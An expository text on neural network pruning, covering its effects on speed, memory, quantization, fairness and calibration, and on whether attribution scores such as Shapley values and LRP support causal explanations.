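| ETAPS | 11.0 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 38.8% | 1.66 |

Much of the gap between Wanda and ETAPS comes from training, not from a better choice of which weights to prune. ETAPS used 32,768 stretches of text, while Wanda used 128. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights with Wanda and then fine-tuned all the remaining ones, perplexity fell from 6,477 to 31.3. ETAPS without its training steps reduced perplexity only to 463.

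ETAPS is still a form of attribution, because its score is a version of the first-order Taylor score. The gradient made a large difference at high sparsity. At 90%, using weight size alone as the score raised perplexity from 21.0 to 32.6. Averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value was just as bad, at 33.2, because positive and negative gradients cancel. ETAPS also computes its gradients in a partly pruned model that has adapted to the missing weights, much as Matryoshka attribution, the learned ranking of Arora and colleagues, does with its masks.

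At 50% sparsity there is much less to gain. ETAPS reached 6.66 on Llama-2-7B, and 6.71 when it used weight size alone. Wanda, which needs no training, reached 6.94 in the comparison with LRP. Wanda is therefore a reasonable starting point for removing half of the weights. LRP is worth the extra computation mainly for isolating a particular behaviour.

At 90%, attribution is competitive only when combined with training, and even then the pruned model is much weaker. ETAPS reaches 38.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the unpruned model and about 32% for models that pruning has ruined. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also didn't try LRP or integrated gradients in place of their own score, so it is unknown whether a more elaborate attribution method would improve the choice of weights.

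## Is a pruned network smaller and faster, and what else changes?

A network with half of its weights set to zero can take up as much memory as before and run no faster. The reduction in memory and running time depends on which parts the engineer removes, how the software stores the rest and what hardware runs the result.

Pruning can change a network's parameter count, memory, operations, delay and energy use by very different amounts. The parameter count is the number of weights and biases. Memory is that number times the bits used for each, plus space for the intermediate values the network computes. A language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each needs about 14 GB for the weights alone. Operations are the multiplications and additions for one input. Delay is how long the user waits, which depends on the operations and on how quickly the processor can fetch the weights from memory.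 Energy use also depends on both, so a lower parameter count or operation count doesn't prove that a network uses less energy.

If an engineer sets the weight from x2 into h1 to zero in the small network, an ordinary program still multiplies x2 by that zero. Deleting h2 instead halves the multiplications in the first layer.

### Fewer weights or fewer operations

A pruned network can have fewer parameters than another and still need more operations. Yeom and colleagues used each score to remove 55% of VGG-16's filters for their task with 15 kinds of scene, then counted the remaining parameters and operations. They counted one multiplication plus one addition as a single operation.

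| Pruned by | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 119.6 | 15.5 |
| Weight size | 56.2 | 8.0 |
| Gradient | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| Taylor | 53.1 | 4.7 |
| LRP | 49.7 | 6.9 |

Pruning by LRP left the fewest parameters, but the network pruned by the Taylor score needed a third fewer operations than the one pruned by LRP. Their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. LRP and weight size mostly removed filters near the output, while the gradient and Taylor scores removed more filters near the input.

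A filter near the input has few weights but uses them many times, because it applies them at every position in the picture. In VGG-16's second layer, a filter has 576 weights and works at 224 · 224 = 50,176 positions, which takes about 29 million multiplications. By the last convolutional layer, the network has reduced the picture to 14 by 14 positions, so a filter with 4,608 weights takes only 0.9 million. Removing a filter from that last layer also deletes 49 inputs to a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, which removes another 200,000 weights that the network uses only once per picture.

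The parameter counts seem to leave out about 15 million convolution weights, since VGG-16's three fully connected layers alone hold 119.6 million parameters in this task. Including these weights probably wouldn't change LRP's position, because LRP removes filters mainly from the layers where each filter has the most weights. The result does not hold on ResNet-50, where the Taylor score left fewer parameters and fewer operations than LRP with the same task and pruning rate.

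### Why scattered zeros save little time

Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying complete tables of numbers. To skip scattered zeros, the software has to record where the remaining weights are. If half of the weights remain, and each takes 16 bits plus another 16 for its position, the pruned table is as large as the original. Using one bit per original weight to mark whether it is zero takes only 8 + 1 = 9 bits per original weight, but the processor has to decode these marks before it can multiply.

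Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that no earlier method for scattered zeros was faster than ordinary dense multiplication at about 50% sparsity. Their method was faster on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It fits most of the remaining weights into a regular pattern that the processor's fastest circuits can use, moves about 18% of them into gaps in that pattern, and stores the last 1% or so separately.

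The gain is limited to generating text, when the model handles a few tokens at a time. When it reads a long prompt, dense multiplication is still faster. A whole model with 30 billion weights used about 21% less memory than its dense version. Throughput was up to 1.41 times that of Flash-LLM, another system for sparse models, so this figure doesn't measure the gain over an unpruned model.

Setting scattered weights to zero doesn't make a network smaller or faster in ordinary software. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested pruned models on a standard processor with llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models locally. The pruned models were no faster than the originals and used no less memory, because llama.cpp stores and multiplies zeros like any other weights.

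Removing whole units avoids this problem, because what remains is a smaller dense network that any software can run. Removing half of the units in every layer leaves only about a quarter of the weights. However, this pruning is coarser, since deleting a unit deletes its useful weights along with the useless ones. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) notes that structured pruning tends to reduce accuracy more than unstructured pruning at the same sparsity.

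### Two out of every four

A compromise called 2:4 sparsity allows at most two non-zero values in each group of four consecutive weights. Since 2020, Nvidia's graphics processors have had circuits that skip the zeros in this pattern and can multiply up to twice as fast as with dense weights. Each remaining weight needs only a 2-bit index to record which of the four positions it occupies.

The 2:4 pattern reduces accuracy because it does not account for how the important weights are distributed. A group of four large weights must lose two of them, even if a group of four tiny ones keeps two. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model pruned with Wanda, Lu and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 before pruning, 7.79 after the lowest-scoring half of the weights is removed, and 11.6 after half is removed in the 2:4 pattern.

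Measured speedups are usually well below twofold. *UniPruning* (2025) reports that 2:4 sparsity made a 7-billion-weight model 1.27 times faster overall. The matrix multiplications became 1.30 to 1.34 times faster, but other steps, such as normalisation, didn't speed up. The gain also depends on how many tokens the processor handles at once. In *SpenseGPT* (2026), sparse multiplication was slower than dense multiplication for small batches and about twice as fast for large ones.

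The main alternative to pruning is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. It rounds the weights to at most 256 values with 8 bits, or 16 with 4 bits. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared the two methods, separately and together, on an 8-billion-weight Llama model running on one H100 GPU. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

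| Version | Weights (GiB) | Prompt tokens read per second | Tokens generated per second, one request | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 bits | 15.0 | 41,400 | 136 | 59.6% |
| 2:4, 16 bits | 9.3 | 40,700 | 115 | 62.4% |
| Dense, 8 bits | 8.5 | 58,900 | 198 | 56.8% |
| 2:4, 8 bits | 6.1 | 74,600 | 234 | 61.2% |

With 16-bit weights, 2:4 sparsity saved memory but did not make the model faster. Going to 8 bits without pruning saved more memory and made the model much faster. Adding 2:4 sparsity to the 8-bit model made it 27% faster at reading prompts and 18% faster at generating text. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

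These accuracies come from a sparse model retrained on 13 billion tokens. Without retraining, an 8-bit model pruned to the 2:4 pattern solved only 2.8% of the math problems. Qin also retrained a sparse model on 1 billion tokens. In 8 bits, its perplexity was 8.25, almost the same as the 8.19 of the model retrained on 13 billion, but it solved 31% of the problems compared with 63%. The two models also trained on different data, but this is still stronger evidence than Mishra's that a model can lose reasoning ability with little change in perplexity.

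Qin concludes that using a lower precision, where the hardware supports it, is better than adding 2:4 sparsity. vLLM, widely used software for running language models, dropped support for 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because few people used it.

### Pruning and fewer bits together

Quantization usually does less damage than pruning because it keeps every weight approximately right. Qin illustrates this with random numbers from a normal distribution. Storing half of them with 8 bits each in the 2:4 pattern takes about as much space as storing all of them with 5 bits each. The error is 36% of the numbers' overall size when half are pruned and 5.5% when all are stored with 5 bits. Using more bits for the remaining numbers doesn't help, since nearly all the error comes from the deleted ones.

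Tests on whole models have given similar results. In *Revisiting Pruning vs Quantization for Small Language Models*, Zhou, Kurz and Zhao found that quantization consistently preserved the abilities of six small models better than pruning did. In the tests by Nema and colleagues, 8-bit storage cut memory by 40% to 45% and lowered average accuracy by less than half a per cent.

Many engineers want both, but the damage from each doesn't simply add up. Bouriel (2026), in *When compression techniques don’t just add up*, measures the difference as

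interaction = score with both − score with pruning − score with fewer bits + original score

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, 30% after pruning and 35% with fewer bits. If the losses added up, the model with both changes would score 25%. If it scores only 10%, the interaction between the two changes is −15 points.

On the small model Falcon3-1B, the interaction was −16 to −20 points for grade-school math and general knowledge, and some combinations solved no math problems. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the interaction was positive, at about 7 points for Falcon and 12 to 14 for a small Llama model. Bouriel suggests that moderate compression might help applications that need factual reliability. It seems at least as likely that a damaged model's answers become closer to random guesses, which can score higher than repeating misconceptions.

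The interactions were largest with 20% to 30% of the weights removed and smaller at 50%. This may only be because scores could fall no further. If heavier pruning alone lowers the score in the example from 40% to 0, the combination can't score below 0, and the interaction becomes 0 − 0 − 35 + 40 = +5. The positive result makes combining the methods look helpful, although the model can no longer do the task.

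Studies disagree about whether it matters if a network is pruned before or after its weights are reduced to fewer bits. Bouriel found that the order changed results by only a point or two. Nema and colleagues found the same for most combinations, but all 16 models that they reduced to 4 bits and then pruned stopped working. When they pruned first, such models had a perplexity of about 20 to 21. They argue that 4-bit weights hold too little information to survive pruning, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the reverse order also ends with 4-bit weights and many zeros. One possible cause is that 4-bit formats store codes that stand for values, so a pruning program that works on the codes could change the wrong weights. Whatever the cause, pruning first is safer, and it lets the rounding adapt to the weights that remain.

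### What average accuracy hides

Accuracy on a small group can fall sharply while overall accuracy barely changes. If a group makes up 5% of the test examples and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) cite Sara Hooker and colleagues (2020) and Cuong Tran and colleagues (2022) as showing that compression increases errors on under-represented groups. They also cite studies that found moderate quantization made models fairer. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, also describes mixed results. It cites two direct comparisons of pruning and quantization in language models, and both found pruning riskier.

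Rare facts are an exception to the pattern that pruning harms rare cases most. Wu and colleagues tested three language models with 11 compression methods on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The models remained more accurate on well-known subjects, but lost a larger share of their original accuracy there. With the 2:4 pattern and a similar one that keeps four weights in eight, the share of original accuracy the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for obscure subjects than overall. Guessing could explain part of this, since a model that guessed an obscure athlete's sport correctly without knowing it may still do so after pruning. But *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes a related finding that rare patterns of activity inside language models survived pruning better than frequent ones.

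Many individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays stable. Under mild compression, such as removing 30% of the weights with Wanda, 22% to 35% of previously correct answers became wrong, while other answers became correct. Confidence in the new errors often stayed fairly high, with a median of about 0.4 to 0.6.

Average bias scores can also hide changes that offset each other. After Wu and colleagues removed 15% of one Llama model's layers, the model's preference for stereotypical answers rose by about 7 percentage points on examples about men and fell by about 9 on examples about women, but its overall score hardly changed. When a bias score does change, the cause may be something other than bias. *UniComp* (2026) suggests that some pruned models resist instructions to prefer one social group because they have become worse at following instructions in general.

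Pruning can also make an ability unreliable without removing it. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that sparsity, especially the 2:4 pattern, sharply reduced how often a model's first attempt at a program was correct. With 100 attempts, the pruned models could still solve some tasks. A test that allows many attempts could therefore miss a large loss that would be noticeable to a user who needs one working answer.

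### Confidence and explanations after pruning

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and tested the pruned models on eight datasets. They chose layers by how little each one changed the direction of its input, a score that Hinostroza and colleagues criticise. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points.

They then checked calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, its confidence is 20 points too high. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages these gaps:

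error = Σ (share of answers in group) · |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

The researchers found that removing attention layers worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. Calibration can improve even when a model becomes useless, because a model that is 1% confident and right 1% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Wu and colleagues found the largest improvements in models that had collapsed.

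Explanations of the pruned models also tended to become less faithful. Tropeano and colleagues explained the predictions with LIME and Kernel SHAP, then measured comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when they deleted the top-ranked words. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing eight attention layers from Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but comprehensiveness under LIME fell from 0.28 to 0.11. But on a task about drawing inferences from text, the same pruning raised comprehensiveness from 0.09 to 0.18. Across all models, datasets and explanation methods, they judged the explanations less faithful after pruning in 67 of 80 cases.

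Part of this decline may come from lower confidence, as Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model's confidence falls to 50% when the top-ranked words are deleted, both before and after pruning. If pruning lowers its confidence on the full text from 90% to 70%, comprehensiveness falls from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the explanation picks out the same words and they matter just as much relative to the other words. The results are therefore stronger evidence that pruning changes how a model responds to missing words than evidence that LIME and Kernel SHAP have stopped working.

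Agreement between the explanations and the words that people had marked as relevant changed much less. This comparison used only a few examples per dataset, and the people often disagreed with one another, but it suggests that someone who judges explanations by whether they look sensible could miss the change. Anyone who relies on a model's explanations should recompute and retest them after pruning, because the earlier tests were run on a different network.

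### What the reference samples leave out

Any score that depends on data can protect only the abilities that the reference samples use. If every sample for the small network is at (0.4, 1, 1), h1 is always off, so LRP, the Taylor score and direct ablation all give it 0. Deleting h1 causes no error on the samples, but the network then outputs 0.6 at (1, 1, 1) instead of 2.6. Similarly, scores from English text may not protect the units a language model needs for Korean, and scores from adult voices may not protect the units a speech model needs for children's voices.

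Adding samples from a small group helps only if they have enough weight in the average. One sample in a thousand will rarely keep a unit from being pruned if the other 999 don't need it. An engineer can give the group more weight, or score each group separately and keep any unit that ranks high for at least one of them. Scoring groups separately protects more abilities but leaves fewer units to prune.

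*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) instead changes what pruning is meant to preserve, by adding a term based on the differences between paired inputs to SparseGPT's objective. The term affects both which weights are removed and how the rest are adjusted. In nine language models, this improved results on two tests of bias without affecting perplexity or accuracy on other tasks.

Better reference samples may not be enough, though. Huang and Fayek (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured the fairness of pruned language models' summaries of people's opinions, and found that the pruning method affected fairness more than the reference samples did.

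There is little evidence that pruning removes a network's reliance on spurious cues, such as a watermark that appears on most pictures of one class. Yeom and colleagues only propose, as future work, using heatmaps to make sure that pruning doesn't introduce such cues. Hatefi and colleagues' heatmaps showed a heavily pruned network relying more on an object's surroundings.

We also have reason to expect ordinary pruning to keep these cues. If a network uses a watermark to recognise horses, and the reference pictures of horses have the watermark, the units that detect it get high scores and survive. To remove them, an engineer has to know about the cue, find the units that respond to it and delete them despite their high scores. The engineer then needs to test the pruned network on pictures of horses without the watermark and on pictures that have the watermark but no horse.

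## Can the scores be read as causal explanations?

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and the highest attribution score goes to the number of bank accounts the applicant holds. A reader could take the score to mean that entering a smaller number would change the network's output, that some hidden unit turned the number into a rejection, or that closing a few accounts would make the applicant less likely to default. These are separate causal claims and need different evidence:

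| Causal claim | Evidence it needs | Methods that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this input would change the model's output | The output for the changed input | Running the model again, gradients for tiny changes, interventional Shapley values for replacements drawn from the data |
| This internal part produces the effect | The output after someone changes the part, alone and together with others | Ablation, swapping in values from another example, learned masks |
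| Changing this variable in the world would change the real outcome | An experiment, or data combined with a causal graph | Randomised trials and causal inference, not attribution alone |

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

The claim about the model's output is the easiest to test, because anyone who can run the model can change an input and see how the output changes. The impossibility theorem is a reason to run this test instead of inferring the answer from Shapley values or integrated gradients. But when inputs depend on one another, "changing an input" can mean changing it alone or letting the others change with it.

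### An input that the model ignores

Suppose a model computes f = x1, while x2 always equals x1 in the data. Both are 1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, so the average output is 0. At (1, 1) the output is 1, so the Shapley values of the two inputs must sum to 1 − 0 = 1.

The result depends on how we define the output when only x2 is known. For interventional Shapley values, we draw x1 from the whole dataset regardless of x2, so the average output is 0. For observational Shapley values, we use only the examples in which x2 is 1. In those examples x1 is also 1, so the average output is 1.

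| Inputs known | Interventional output | Observational output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting scores for x1 and x2 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the same model, with inputs of 0 and 1, to argue that observational values are a mistake. They distinguish a property of the real object from the number that the program receives. Two properties may be linked in the world, but someone can change one number without changing the other. Interventional values require no causal fact except that the inputs cause the output. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut of treating inputs as independent was the right calculation, and replacing it with a better estimate of the observational values makes SHAP worse.

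Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds that observational values amount to averaging the scores from two incompatible causal assumptions. If x1 causes x2 and the root cause gets the credit, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. If x2 causes x1, the scores are reversed. The average gives each input 0.5, so the calculation treats a correlation as causation in both directions.

The main objection to interventional values is that they need the model's output at points such as (−1, 1), which never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this matters, using simulated data for which the right explanation was known. Each example had 20 inputs. In ordinary examples all 20 were close to the same value, and in outliers the first five were close to the opposite value. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy,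 so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five inputs. Interventional values failed this test in about a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more, while observational values failed far less often.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the question. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's highest-scoring inputs with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. In a second test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because the model had used only some of the genes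 in each correlated group.

The loan test measures changes in the model's output, which interventional values are meant to capture. It doesn't show that the applicants would repay more reliably. The gene test supports using observational values to choose which genes to study, but a high rank doesn't show that a gene is a cause, because genes that merely vary together with one of the 40 can also rank high.

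Interventional values are the better choice for pruning inputs from an existing model. In the example, an engineer can delete x2 without changing the model's output, although its observational score is as high as that of x1. Chen and colleagues show that the observational value of body mass index can be nonzero even when a mortality model doesn't receive it as an input.

### Why equally accurate models rely on different inputs

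If x1 always equals x2, the data can't tell us which of them a model should use. All four of these models make the same predictions, but their interventional scores at (1, 1) are different:

| Model | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3·x1 − 2·x2 | 3 | −2 |

The observational scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for all four. The model that training produces depends on factors unrelated to the outcome, such as the random starting weights or the penalty on large weights. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso penalty in the gene test with one that tends to share weight among correlated inputs, the interventional scores spread across the correlated genes too.

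Real inputs are rarely identical, but a limited dataset has a similar effect. If two models' accuracies differ by less than the sampling error, the data support both. This is why Fisher and colleagues propose a range of scores, and it may partly explain why Grundy's gene lists were unstable.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are equal and unrelated to the answer, and a model computes x1 − x2, which is 0 for every real example. Shuffling x1 breaks the match between the inputs and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so x1 gets a permutation importance of 2. The score correctly describes the model's formula, but x1 carries no information about the answer.

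The difference between formula and behaviour can matter for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. In the new version, the interventional score for sex was zero, but the observational scores were similar in both versions. The zero means that changing only the recorded sex does not change the prediction. It does not mean that the network treated women and men alike, and it did not, because it could still infer sex from other inputs.

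### Adding knowledge of what causes what

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, ask how the model's output would change if someone changed a variable in the world, before anyone measured the inputs. They define the output for a known set of inputs S as

v(S) = average of f(X), given do(X_S = x_S)

where "do" means that someone sets those variables, and the change then spreads along the arrows of the causal graph. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal to 1, and a model that reads only x1 outputs 1. The input x2 then gets a score, all of it for an indirect effect.

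One example is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Interventional Shapley values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Causal Shapley values explain the two days differently because they credit the season for its effect on the temperature.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had proposed a simpler way to use causal knowledge. They keep the observational outputs but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This needs only a partial ordering of the inputs, and it gives root causes most of the credit. For the model f = x1 at (1, 1), the four kinds of Shapley value are:

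| What is true in the world | Interventional | Observational | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Something else causes both | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Heskes and colleagues object to the asymmetric result in the last row. If a third variable causes both inputs, changing x2 in the world wouldn't change x1 or the output, so x2 shouldn't get any credit. They also show that adding an arrow with no effect to the graph can change the asymmetric values. For a network that computes XOR and outputs 1, the two inputs normally score 0.25 each. Assuming x1 comes before x2 changes the scores to 0 and 0.5, even if x1 has no influence on x2.

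In a census dataset like the one above, Frye, Rowat and Feige put age, sex, race and native country before the other inputs. The score for sex rose from fairly small to the largest, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. The new score is useful for an audit, but it describes the model's predictions under an assumed order and does not estimate how sex affects income.

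Software can calculate these values, but the user has to supply the causal knowledge. The package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the user to state the causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state which groups of inputs are confounded, meaning that they share an unmeasured cause. Papers also differ in their terms. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses "interventional" for changes in the world, which Heskes and colleagues call "causal".

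### An input that only removes noise

Suppose we want to predict a signal that is 1 or −1 equally often. The input x1 is the signal plus random noise with a variance of 9, and the input x2 is the noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x1 is 4, x2 is 3 and the output is 1. With a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of −3.

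So x2 gets a score three times the size of the output, although on its own it says nothing about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another input. It also can't be pruned. The mean squared errors of the best linear predictions are:

| Inputs used | Error |
|---|---|
| x2 only | 1.0 |
| x1 only | 0.9 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014, using the weights of linear models. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived the scores for a more general case, where the noise in the two inputs is only partly shared. Permutation importance, LIME, integrated gradients, and both interventional and observational Shapley values gave the suppressor a non-zero score. The suppressor's weight can be more than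 twice that of the informative input, so keeping only the top-ranked inputs doesn't solve the problem.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. Deletion tests won't reveal the mistake, since removing age makes the predictions worse.

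The example also shows that editing the input x2 differs from changing the noise it records. If someone edits x2 from 3 to 5 and leaves x1 alone, the model's output falls from 1 to −1. If the actual noise rises from 3 to 5, x1 becomes 6, x2 becomes 5 and the output stays at 1. The signal, which the model is predicting, is 1 in both cases. Changing the input x2 therefore changes the output, even though changing the noise would not change the signal.

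Haufe's 2014 remedy scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, this gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Brain-imaging researchers use the correction, as in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-input example and extends the work to networks and other non-linear models.

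### Is the score wrong, or the way people read it?

One reply is that the score is justified because the model depends on the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the answer, and most attribution methods are designed to measure the first. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs is asking a different question from a doctor who wants to know whether a model relies on real signs of disease. The ordinary score is right for the developer, because pruning x2 for having zero covariance with the output would ruin the model.

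Ewald and colleagues make a related distinction between an input that is informative on its own and one that adds information once the other inputs are known. No single score can measure both. Neither input of XOR helps predict the output on its own, although the two together determine it. A rule that gives zero to every input that is individually unrelated to the output would therefore score both at zero. That seems a serious objection to using such a rule to define importance.

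But XOR also supports the critics' point about causes. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent coin flips and the outcome is x1 XOR x2, so both inputs cause the outcome. Now suppose instead that the outcome and x2 are independent coin flips, x1 is a measurement of the outcome, and x2 is noise that flips the measurement, so x1 is the outcome XOR x2. Here x2 is a suppressor and has no effect on the outcome. Both cases produce the same data and therefore the same best model, so no score calculated from the data and the model can distinguish a cause from a suppressor.

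Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a causal graph to separate the two. In their simulated example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the reading is 130. For a patient who ate 25 grams of carbohydrates, we would expect 95 without diabetes and 135 with it, so diabetes is very likely. For a patient who ate 100 grams, we would expect 125 without diabetes, so breakfast explains the reading. Observational Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative relation to diabetes, as if a large breakfast protected against it.

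The false relation appears when we compare people with the same glucose reading, because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Martin and Haufe instead calculate how much information each input gives about the outcome when someone sets the other inputs by intervention. Setting the glucose level breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. Information about breakfast still counts towards the score for glucose, because it makes the glucose reading easier to interpret.

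Martin and Haufe calculate that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrates a negative score here. The two methods measure different things. Entering a larger breakfast lowers the model's estimate of the risk, even though eating one doesn't lower the risk itself.

### Scores on a watermark

The reply that the scores correctly describe the model assumes that they reflect what the model has learned, which is doubtful for images. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none.

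The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92% of the time on test pictures similar to their training pictures, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the other two versions showed no comparable drop.

The attribution scores hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues measured how much of the score fell on the watermarked area, using integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and two other methods. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained over 45% of the variation in this measure, while the network's training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark a high score, much as an edge detector would.

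Clark and colleagues used the absolute values of the scores, which can hide whether the network counts a watermark as evidence for "dog" or subtracts it as noise. Still, a bright watermark in a heatmap is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Changing the test pictures and measuring the accuracy gave better evidence in the same experiment.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case of an accurate but misleading pattern. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

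Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A faithful attribution method would correctly show that entering "asthma" lowers the predicted risk.

The model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma because they had received intensive care, and acting on the prediction would have taken that care away. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and the average for all patients is 10%. The model would put patients with asthma in the low-risk group, the hospital would send them home, and their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%. Checking the model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal this problem, because those with asthma had received intensive care.

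Even a correct causal estimate could mislead here. Under the hospitals' old policy, having asthma may really have lowered a patient's risk of dying, because it led to better treatment. But the hospitals needed to know what would happen to these patients if they changed the policy. Predicting that requires a causal graph that includes the treatment.

The readable scores helped in this case because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they could see that something was wrong and look for the reason. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it could have learned the asthma pattern and others that nobody would notice. If the scores had instead shown a false pattern that sounded plausible, they might have made the doctors more confident in it.

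### When the rest of the network compensates

Anyone with a network's weights can remove an internal part to test whether it produces an effect, but the removal can also change what the other parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B during factual recall, another attention layer's effect grew and compensated for the loss.

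Suppose layer A adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer and a later layer B adds 0.5. When we remove A, B's contribution rises to 2.0. The total falls only from 2.5 to 2.0, so ablation gives A a score of 0.5, although A supplied most of the total in the intact network. An engineer deciding whether to prune A while keeping B needs the ablation score of 0.5, but someone who wants to know what produced the answer needs A's original contribution of 2.0.

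Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation for single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete on average but varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss. They describe two mechanisms. One is the final normalisation layer. If removing a head shrinks a token's numbers by a tenth overall, the layer divides by a smaller value, and every remaining contribution grows by about 11%. The other involves small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and do so less once the head is gone. So compensation doesn't always mean that the network has another component that can do the same job.

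Single removals also miss joint effects, such as those of duplicate units or of Mishra's cancelling neurons. Removing parts in pairs would reveal some of these effects, but a model with 336 heads, like the one Mishra tested, has 56,280 pairs. Testing pairs can also miss effects that involve three heads. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account of n parts would require testing all 2ⁿ combinations. Causal Attribution Pruning masks one head at a time, so its scores support claims only about single removals. Successful pruning is even weaker evidence for a causal explanation, because the toy networks of Yeom and colleagues still worked after losing quite different sets of neurons.

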